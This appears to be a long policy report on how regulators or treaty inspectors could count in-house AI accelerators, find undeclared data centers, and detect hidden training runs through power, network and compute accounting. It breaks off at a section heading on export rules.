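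Arms control offers a good precedent for counting without full access. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, some of them to confirm the number of warheads on a missile. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Counting accelerators requires even less disclosure, because inspectors have to see the chip, its label and perhaps the result of a test program, but not the operator's models, code or customer data.

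Opening trays interrupts little work. If 300 checks each stopped a job running on 10,000 accelerators for ten minutes, the total loss would be 500,000 chip-hours, or 0.07% of what a fleet of a million accelerators supplies in a month. The operator could reduce this loss by saving the job's progress before shutting down the tray. An inspector should wait beside the rack until the tray is shut down, because an unwatched delay of several hours would give the operator time to fetch the right chip.

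Security is a more serious concern, since a thief or saboteur could use a full inventory to locate every accelerator. The operator could keep the list in a secure room on its own premises, where inspectors would compare it with the suppliers' records. They would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the list. If anyone later altered an entry, the list would no longer match the hash. The operator may also fear that an inspector's instruments contain something harmful. Inspectors can bring two identical instruments and let the operator choose one to take apart while they use the other.

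The escort must not be able to choose which racks the inspectors see. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say one defendant worked with the customer's executives to manage access during audits. If an operator refuses to open a selected rack, the inspectors should record the check as unverified and ask for another way to confirm the contents. The Bureau of Industry and Security also records a check as unverified when its officers can't complete it. Permanent exemptions are worse than occasional refusals. If the operator may exclude 2% of a million accelerators as too sensitive to inspect, the sample provides no evidence about those 20,000 chips, however many of the others the inspectors check.

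## Could an operator keep accelerators at sites it has not declared?

Inspectors can visit and meter only the sites they know about, so they need evidence from outside the operator's declaration to learn whether it has more accelerators elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat detecting undeclared accelerators as a separate goal of verification. They divide it in two because the accelerators could be inside a data center that inspectors already know about or at a separate site.

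Most of the literature is about secret sites. A hyperscaler has less need of one because it already runs many data centers full of ordinary servers. It could install accelerators in one of them without constructing a new building or making the neighbors suspicious.

A cheater will usually choose the method least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is therefore only about as strong as its weakest part. An exact count of chips at the declared sites is of little use if the operator can easily put chips elsewhere.

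### Track the chips or search for the data centers?

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory and also search for secret data centers, but they expect the tracking to be more reliable, mainly because a data center can be big enough to matter and still too small to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The chips don't look distinctive from a distance, and a state could probably disguise their cooling.

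A search would also turn up mostly data centers that aren't used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI. Some would run classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection. Chips are closer than buildings to what the rules cover, and few factories make them.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that searching may work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter. At the same power per chip, such a site would draw about 60 MW. Even then, they consider searching less robust than tracking.

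Training spread over several sites weakens that exception. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. If this made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model on TPU systems in several data centers, linked by its own network.

Scher and Thiergart think a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the research institute where they wrote their report, explains that companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break laws. This is a good reason to doubt that Google would build a secret campus, but a weaker reason to rely on finding data centers, because a regulator could get the address of every building Google owns and still not know which of them contain TPUs.

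Tracking the chips is therefore the better main method for in-house accelerators, even under domestic rules. It is also easier than tracking merchant chips, because there is usually only one owner to follow. A list of buildings is still useful, so the operator should have to declare all its data centers, including those without accelerators, and let inspectors visit some of them. If 3 of 200 buildings declared to have no accelerators contained hidden ones, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have only about a 27% chance of visiting at least one of the three. They should therefore also use power readings to decide where to go.

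### Following each chip from factory to scrapyard

Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody as a main way to rule out undeclared clusters. Inspectors would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction.

For an in-house fleet, the chain of custody would start with a production count in which suppliers list every chip's serial number. Each company that handles a chip would record when it arrived and who received it next, and the operator would then record every move, repair and disposal. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the suppliers' list. For each one, the operator would have to show them the chip, name a buyer who confirms the purchase, or prove that it destroyed the chip.

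Suppose an operator keeps 5,000 of its 35,000 accelerators in an undeclared hall but lists them at its declared ones. One in seven listed chips would then be in the undeclared hall, and inspectors who picked twenty chips at random from the list would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even without knowing that the hall exists.

The operator could still put copied labels on substitutes, or have chips made that never appear on the suppliers' list. It could also divert chips in transit and blame shipping delays. At Amazon's rate of about 6,200 AI chips a day, a two-week trip from supplier to rack would put nearly 87,000 in transit at any time, enough to hide many missing chips. Inspectors could limit this by setting a deadline for each chip's arrival and tracing the late ones.

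Baker and colleagues class satellite images, inspections of suspect sites, suppliers' information and open-source research (searching public documents and news) only as supplements, meaning methods that cannot meet a verification goal alone or that a cheater could clearly get around. Supplements still make it harder to hide accelerators. For example, satellites would miss a data center built underwater, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

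### What a search could find

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates how useful various methods would be for finding clusters of 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It rates them separately for a government searching its own territory and for countries checking on each other. The ratings are based on informed judgment, not tests.

| Method | Domestic search | International search |
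|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful from 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 | the same |
| Electricity monitoring | somewhat useful from 10,000 | very useful from 10,000 |
| Supply-chain tracking | very useful from 1,000, somewhat useful below | very useful at every size |
| Interviews and human intelligence | very useful from 100, somewhat useful at 16 | somewhat useful at every size |
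| Whistleblowers | somewhat useful at every size | very useful at every size |

Koopmanschap and Barten also report results from a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every one in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

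Detection gets harder at around that size because smaller data centers can use more common cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center may cover only about 2,000 square meters but need a row of cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter container.

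A full Ironwood system, with 9,216 TPUs drawing nearly 10 MW, is therefore at the limit. It would need about ten weeks at 40% of its peak to pass a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit will also allow more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. On those figures, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would support about 23,000 in 2028.

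Recognizing a data center is also easier than finding one. If a program checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which concentrated on large and visible sites, had located facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Most of the other 85% were not hidden. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW are less likely to be reported and could add up to a lot of computing power. At Omaha's present ratio of H100-equivalents to megawatts, a site just under 100 MW could have more than 80,000 H100-equivalents.

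The greater difficulty with a hyperscaler is that images show the building and its cooling but not the chips inside. Epoch AI estimates Omaha's computing power by combining images with regulatory filings, a model of the cooling equipment, and assumptions about which TPUs were available. The images would look much the same if ordinary servers produced part of the heat.

According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, thermal images of chillers and substations show that a site has started running, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu sells such images and gives no detection rate, but the physics is sound. The images could help an inspector check whether a building that the operator calls unfinished is already in use, though they would not reveal chips that are switched off.

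Electricity records have a similar size limit. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but many other customers have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, along with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has secretly become a data center.

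A domestic regulator could do better by searching utility accounts for the operator's name instead of looking for unusual loads. Utilities know who pays each bill, so they could list every account held by the operator and its subsidiaries, and the regulator could compare the addresses with the declaration. This could reveal a leased hall with 5,000 accelerators, even though its 6 MW load is too small to stand out. It would miss a hall whose landlord pays for the electricity and any site that runs on its own generators.

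The delivery addresses held by the company that assembles TPU servers could also reveal sites of any size. Suppliers of transformers and chillers would be less help in finding small sites, because they sell to all kinds of customers. An operator could hide its sites' addresses from the assembler by taking every delivery at one warehouse and moving the racks itself, though it would then need to hide the trucking. Wasil and colleagues would search customs records for unexplained surges in imports. Those records could show that more accelerators had entered a country than the operator declared there.

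All the physical methods get weaker when an operator spreads its chips out. A satellite search that would almost certainly find one 120 MW site would probably miss twenty 6 MW sites. But 20 secret sites need 20 leases and power supplies, and many more staff. If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering each site independently, they would have a 64% chance of discovering at least one. A hyperscaler could avoid most of that risk by using space in its ordinary data centers, which is another reason to inspect them.

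### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

For methods that rely on people reporting a site, the number who know about it matters more than the site's size. If 200 people knew and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. The true rate is unknown, and an operator would choose people it expected to keep quiet.

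A secret training run would probably involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 529 names in the published credits for Meta's Llama 3 model and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. They warn that fewer people could be needed as AI takes over more of the engineering. Someone would still have to install the racks, but a site that needed only a few technicians would have few potential whistleblowers.

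People also have to know they are seeing a violation. A technician who installs TPUs in a leased hall has no reason to think the operator left that hall out of a confidential declaration. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and give them regular in-person contact with inspectors. To keep the full inventory confidential, the operator could tell employees only what it had declared about the buildings where they work.

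Rewards for whistleblowers may help. Wasil and colleagues cite the SEC's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people received $83 million after the investment bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million. That program covers violations of securities law, so people who report a false declaration of accelerators would need a separate program unless the declaration also misled investors. The penalties would also have to be large, because a fifth of a $1 million fine is $200,000, which may not persuade an engineer to risk a career.

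Inspectors could also interview construction workers, technicians and engineers without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could ask each person separately which buildings they had worked in and what they had installed there. People who had agreed on a false story would find it hard to keep the details consistent. The table rates interviews above whistleblowers for domestic searches and below them for international ones. That makes sense, because a government can question people on its own territory, while foreign inspectors can interview only those they are allowed to meet.

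National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the operator's cooperation, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency often learned of violations from national agencies. Intercepts would reveal little about a secret training run, because the accelerators' heaviest traffic stays inside the data center. A run spread over several sites would send some of this traffic between buildings, but a hyperscaler like Google can carry it on its own network. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspected site, but someone has to place them nearby.

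In a domestic audit of an American company, the regulator would probably rely on documents and testimony rather than intelligence agencies. Under a treaty, those agencies may be the only source of information about sites that a government is helping to hide.

### What chip smuggling suggests

Smuggling is the best-documented case of AI chips disappearing from official view. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip had about the computing power of one H100, the total was roughly 2% of the AI computing capacity that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The same share of Google's TPU capacity would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

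The number of H100s smuggled into China is very uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts it between 100,000 and 1 million. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess how many others exist. Known schemes totaling 50,000 chips, for example, would imply 100,000 smuggled chips overall if half of all smuggling was still hidden, and 500,000 if 90% was.

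The 2% does not apply directly to in-house fleets, because smuggling depends heavily on resale. According to Tavenner's interview, a merchant chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Most TPUs skip those steps, and a stolen one has limited use without the rest of Google's system, so diverting in-house chips to someone else should be harder.

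None of this makes it harder for the operator to hide chips from a regulator. The operator already has the software, the network and trained staff, and it needs no buyer. It also controls the register, and no customer would complain about missing deliveries. A smuggler, by contrast, has to deceive the chip designer, the exporting government and often a server maker.

In-house chips are therefore probably harder to steal or smuggle but easier for their owner to conceal, unless someone checks the suppliers' records. If an inspector has those records, single ownership helps, because every missing chip can be traced to the same company. There is no comparable evidence on how often hyperscalers would try to hide accelerators. No regulator has yet made the four companies declare their whole fleets, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that they would not.

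### Chips installed before monitoring began

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when monitoring starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin with the largest clusters. Authorities would register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. The smallest, down to 16, could take two years. This would cover most chips quickly, because a few large facilities hold most of them.

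Old supplier records would help with an in-house fleet, but they may lack serial numbers or have gaps. If the records for a million older accelerators were accurate to within 2%, up to 20,000 could be missing and no one could prove it. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps verify many existing chips retroactively. It would also help to give operators a period to correct their first declaration without penalty, since an operator that had lost track of some chips would then have no reason to hide the mistake.

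Such a leftover stock could remain dangerous as it ages, because better training methods would let it train more capable models than before, even as it fell behind the newest fleets. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so after three years they would do about four times as much with the same electricity. But they also cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after three years an operator could train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the computing power.

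### A company alone or with its government's help

A company acting alone could fairly easily hide 5,000 accelerators from satellites, especially in an ordinary data center. Hiding them from an inspector who has the suppliers' serial numbers would be much harder, because the company would need substitutes that passed inspection, forged records of sales or disposals, or help from several suppliers. Its employees could also report it at any point, and if the law protected whistleblowers, the company could not legally punish them for talking to the regulator.

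Most of these obstacles would be smaller if the operator's government helped. The government could classify the site, keep inspectors out, order the local utility to withhold its records and prosecute anyone who talked. It could also supply the power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and they think a state could secretly provide hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites.

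The government would find it harder to supply chips in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified programs will probably have bought their chips through channels inspectors can trace. Suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea hold much of the evidence for the four hyperscalers, and Washington could not order secrecy there as easily as at home. A country that made its own dies, memory and servers could suppress the suppliers' list as well, and foreign inspectors would then depend mainly on informants and their own intelligence agencies.

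## Can an audit tell what the accelerators are used for?

An accelerator looks the same whatever it is computing. The same TPUs can train models, run them or serve cloud customers, and an operator can switch a chip to a different job in minutes. Meta designed MTIA largely for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see, but an inspector would see racks similar to those holding TPUs.

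The difficulty also depends on the rule. If a site may run finished models but not train any, the inspector only has to detect training. That rule would not suit a whole hyperscaler fleet, because Google and Amazon's customers routinely train models on these chips. If the rule covers only training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, most training is legal, so the inspector has to find out how large each run was or show that the chips were doing something else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as models gain more of their ability from extra computing during inference.

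### Logs, customers and staff

The least intrusive evidence is in records the operator already keeps. The logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips normally list when each job started, how many chips it used and which account submitted it. An inspector can add up the chip-hours and look for large groups of chips used together for weeks. Billing data also helps because, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out, a customer who rents many accelerators joined by a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

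A log is weak evidence of what chips were used for because the operator can relabel a job without changing any total. Rented chips are easier to check because the customer has records too. The roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon in Indiana supply about 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an inspector could check whether Anthropic's bills cover roughly that many. Amazon would need Anthropic's help to hide a run of its own on those chips. But no outside company has a matching record of what Google's own researchers ran on Google's TPUs.

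Interviews can test the labels in the log and help find hidden sites. Inspectors could compare the schedule with engineers' accounts of which models they trained, when, and on how many chips. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well precedented, but are unsure how effective they would be because accomplices may lie convincingly. Interviews are also better at revealing that a run took place than at showing how many chip-hours it used.

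### Detecting training from power use

Large training runs draw power in a regular cycle that a meter can detect. When thousands of chips train one model together, they compute for most of a second, then exchange results before starting the next step. Their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, so the site's load rises and falls roughly once a second. When chips run a finished model, requests arrive irregularly, so the load has no such cycle.

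In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data. Their program follows the beat as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the program detected it in at least 96% of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the rate of the rack meters on the Kuma cluster, detection fell to 33%.

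They also tried eight ways of disguising the run. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts. The strongest version hid 73% of five-minute samples, but the program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. This disguise also made training much less efficient, and in an experiment with a small model, reaching the same result took 93% more computing.

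A large battery could disguise training better, because it could smooth the load without slowing the training. Kimpson and his co-authors did not model one. Operators may install batteries anyway to protect the grid, so having one would not prove bad intent. The inspector would still need a meter between the battery and the chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the chip's power draw while it trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training was easiest to recognize by the brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's weights. The hardest disguise to detect was a mix of ordinary inference and low-rank adaptation, a kind of training that changes only a small set of added weights and so needs very short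 updates.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect hidden training from the chips' built-in readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained their detector against them. In the last round, the evader could study the previous round's detector. A cloud company could use this method to check its customers, but it is weak evidence about the company itself, because the company's own software reports the readings.

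Both detectors learn from examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. This avoids guessing how an operator might disguise training.

| Experiment | Signal | Main result | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | built-in readings, nine Nvidia models | 98.2% of samples classified correctly | 43–87% of unfamiliar disguised training detected |
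| Gargiulo and Kulp | current sensor, one H200 | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | current sensor, one H200 | at least 99.9% of training samples flagged, including five disguises | none detected in some cases where the reference recordings were faulty |
| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated power of a whole site | at least 96% of five-minute samples detected | 27% of samples detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

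These are good results for experiments with deliberate attempts to mislead the detector, but the researchers chose the disguises themselves. An operator with months to prepare might find better ones.

The failure in Kimpson's experiment is the most worrying for an audit, because the operator controls the chip while the inspector records its permitted work. About 28 minutes of recordings set the threshold for an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the recording sessions closely and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

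Scale is another problem. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if alarms were that frequent on each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at the same time, which a large training run would trigger.

At a site where training is legal, even a perfect training detector would only partly show what the accelerators are used for. A beat in Google's power load could come from a declared run, a recommendation system or a forbidden run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify which run a beat belongs to or how large that run is. The method would be most useful in halls that the operator has declared to run only finished models.

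### Network layout and bandwidth limits

A network diagram reveals more about the operator's designs than a power reading does, but it helps an inspector narrow the search for large training runs. Chips that train a large model together need fast connections, so a hall without them is poorly suited to such a run. Having fast connections doesn't prove that a hall is used for training, because those in Google's 9,216-chip Ironwood systems are also useful for running very large models.

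Inspectors could go further and restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough for users' questions and the model's answers, but too slow for several groups to train one model efficiently.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the groups must exchange two bytes per parameter after every step. At 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours. A group producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, would use less than 1% of the link. The chips in a single group could still train together, but 128 Ironwoods working at 40% of peak would need more than 13 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

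Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code. That makes them one of the more practical options, at least for halls that only run finished models. They would be costly for a fleet built around much larger groups of chips, and an operator would still need unrestricted halls for legal training. Training methods that compress updates or exchange them less often would weaken the limits.

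### How much work remains unexplained?

Compute accounting, which subtracts verified work from everything the chips could have done, avoids having to recognize a forbidden run.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, which supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified records account for 95% of that, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running for the full 30 days.

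The inspector then calculates how large a training run the remaining chip-hours could support. An Ironwood TPU working at 40% of its 8-bit peak performs about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so 3.6 million chip-hours are enough for a run of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. On Nvidia's older A100, at 40% of its 16-bit peak, the same chip-hours would yield 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

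A forbidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 15 million Ironwood chip-hours. The inspector can rule out such a run within a single month if the records account for at least 79% of these 100,000 chips' hours, so 95% is more than enough. But an operator could use the unexplained 5% every month and reach the threshold in a little over four months, so the inspector has to carry the unexplained chip-hours forward from one month to the next.

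The required accuracy also rises with the size of the fleet. With a million Ironwoods, 5% of a month's capacity is 36 million chip-hours, enough for two forbidden runs. The records would have to account for about 98% of that month's capacity to rule out even one. Auditors who checked each site separately could miss a forbidden run, because the unexplained capacity might be acceptable at every site but far too large in total.

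Much of the remainder will come from broken or idle chips, and rack meters can support a claim that chips were idle. The operator may also have overstated the work it did. If a job needs six hours and the operator records eight, the chips are free for two of the hours recorded as work. To catch this, an inspector needs a good estimate of how long each job should take. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an unsolved research problem.

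Power readings alone do little to shrink the remainder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much energy an A100 uses per operation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). For 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being processed. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying numbers that make more of the circuitry switch. An inspector who doesn't know the numbers has to allow for the highest energy use per operation. If the declared work used less than that, the operator can use the difference for hidden work.

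In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. This calculation combines several worst cases that might not occur together, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41%.

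The bound fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions the researchers considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. For 100,000 chips, 5.9% of a month's capacity is about 4.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than the remainder in the example. The measurements come from A100s in a laboratory, so the percentages could be quite different for a TPU.

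### Recording and re-running the work

The surest way to check a declared job is to run it again and compare the results. The inspector first needs a record of the original run that the operator cannot change afterward. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes making that record with network recorders.

The recorders sit on every network cable that leaves a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. They hash each batch of traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of the jobs it belongs to.

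Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a small set of isolated computers in its data center, which check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the output with the original. If everything matches, the inspector learns only that the sample passed, so customers' data and the operator's models stay on site.

As with spot checks of chips, if 3,000 samples all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. If each record represented the same amount of work, that limit would be 72,000 of the 72 million chip-hours in the example. The confidence applies only to work that appears in the records, so a hidden job that sent nothing through the recorders would still be part of the unexplained remainder.

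A recorder on the outside cables therefore works mainly by making it hard to get hidden results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which gives a detailed design for such a recorder, says the device does not directly prevent covert work. But a trained model is of little use if it can never leave the chips that trained it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte of data, which would be hard to pass off as answers to users.

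Training is harder to record than inference because the traffic that would identify the work mostly stays inside the cluster. The inspector would have to either treat the whole training cluster as one group or put recorders on its much faster internal network. Cankaya expects the second option to be expensive and suggests recording only random samples of that traffic.

This monitoring equipment is not ready to install. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but this is a goal rather than an estimate. Many of the parts can already be bought, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use similar recorders. But nobody has yet built the hard-wired filter needed to stop an operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic, and it is unclear how much of a real data center's traffic an operator could reproduce exactly.

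Re-running a job takes less computation if the checker repeats only part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that saves the intermediate results between blocks of a model's layers, so that a checker can pick one block and recompute it. The accelerators doing the original work need no special security features, but the checking machine relies on a protected area of its own processor.

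Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. With these cryptographic proofs, the operator could show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. According to Cankaya, one system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, one chip would need four weeks for 3,000 proofs. Several hundred chips could do it in an hour or two, but the largest models would take much longer. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding in an accelerator's normal arithmetic.

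### Checking work on the operator's own chips

Rounding is a particular problem for in-house chips. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, which can then change a model's output. Cankaya says that to reproduce a result exactly, the inspector needs to know the chip model, the model's weights, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

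The inspector can buy Nvidia chips and obtain most of their standard software independently. An operator's own accelerator may use a compiler and low-level programs that no one outside the company has. The inspector could get TPUs, and later Trainium chips, from outside customers, but would probably have to borrow Maia and MTIA machines from Microsoft and Meta.

A borrowed machine could be rigged to confirm false records. Cankaya proposes giving it the inputs but not the output the operator claimed, so that it normally has to do the calculation. A simpler computer that the inspector trusts then compares the machine's output with the claimed one. The inspector would still have to isolate the machine and clear its memory first, because the operator could have stored the expected answers there.

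Software that imitates the chip's rounding would let an inspector run checks without borrowing the machine each time. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, though the program is not yet optimized for speed. An inspector could anonymously rent time on a TPU or Trainium chip through the cloud, run test calculations, and check that the software rounds the same way. This would help guard against an operator giving a false description of its chip.

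The power experiments may not transfer easily to in-house accelerators either. All the chip measurements described above used Nvidia hardware. When trained on eight Nvidia chip models and tested on a ninth, Rahman and Tajdari's detector classified at least 99.4% of samples correctly. But detectors trained on a single consumer model often scored below 50% on data-center chips. A TPU's design differs from all of these, so an inspector would probably need new recordings from TPUs.

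Kimpson's method suits in-house chips better because the inspector makes the recordings on the operator's own hardware and needs no separate supply of chips. However, it also relies more on the operator being honest during those sessions. The experiment used a single small model, whereas a hyperscaler runs many kinds of work, and the inspector would have to record all of them.

### Are rules on data-center computation verifiable yet?

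*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries cannot yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Its main proposal requires special monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides trust to examine confidential records.

They reach this conclusion under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training among many sites with little loss of efficiency, better methods rapidly reduce the computing needed for a given ability, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

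The assumption about split training still looks prudent, although there is some reason for optimism. In the 2026 simulations, the program that looks for a beat in a site's power detected every run even when training made up only a fifth of the AI load, so splitting a run among busy sites would not be enough to hide it from that program. But the simulations covered only chips that exchange results about once a second, and chips training across distant sites may do so much less often.

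Compute accounting gets harder each year because training methods are improving quickly. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If a regulator lowered its threshold to match, the share of a month's compute from 100,000 Ironwoods that it could leave unexplained would fall from 21% to 7% after one year and 2.3% after two. The 2.3% is less than the 5.9% that power readings left unexplained in the best case on the A100.

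The two assumptions about secrecy matter less when a government audits a company under its own laws. Scher and Thiergart note that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. A regulator's staff might read the job logs, question the engineers and watch a re-run on the operator's own machines, none of which a rival state would readily allow. Such an audit could begin before the special hardware exists and should have a good chance of detecting a large forbidden run that many employees knew about.

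The evidence from 2026 suggests that an audit cannot yet tell what the accelerators are used for well enough to support an agreement between rival states. Researchers have tested power sensors on single chips and simulated sites, and the network recorders still need parts that nobody has built. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both kinds of device until there is substantial further progress. The five-year estimate is a judgment about how quickly funded engineers could solve these problems, counted from when governments or companies begin serious work.

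## Who would have the legal power and the staff to run such audits?

All the methods described so far require someone who can demand the operator's records and enter its buildings. Nobody outside the companies appears to have a general power to do this to count accelerators in US data centers. The federal government had part of this power for a little over a year. Today it can demand more information about exported chips than about chips that stay in the country.

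### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is the closest the United States has come to requiring a fleet declaration. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied regardless of who designed the chips, so it covered TPUs as fully as Nvidia's GPUs.

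Until the department set its own threshold, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. About 21,700 Ironwood TPUs would reach that speed at their 8-bit peak. An operator could have put 20,000 Ironwoods in each of five data centers, or 5,000 accelerators in a leased hall, without having to report any of them.

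The order required a figure for computing power rather than a chip count, and its reporting section had no procedure for checking that figure. The Defense Production Act, on which the order relied, goes further by allowing the president to require reports from companies and inspect their records and premises. Courts have apparently not tested whether that power extends to routine peacetime audits of AI hardware.

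President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as a letter to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms. A later president could restore the duty if Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, but that president's successor could cancel it in a day. A statute would be a safer basis for a chain of custody, which loses much of its value if the records have a gap of several years.

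### What export rules reach

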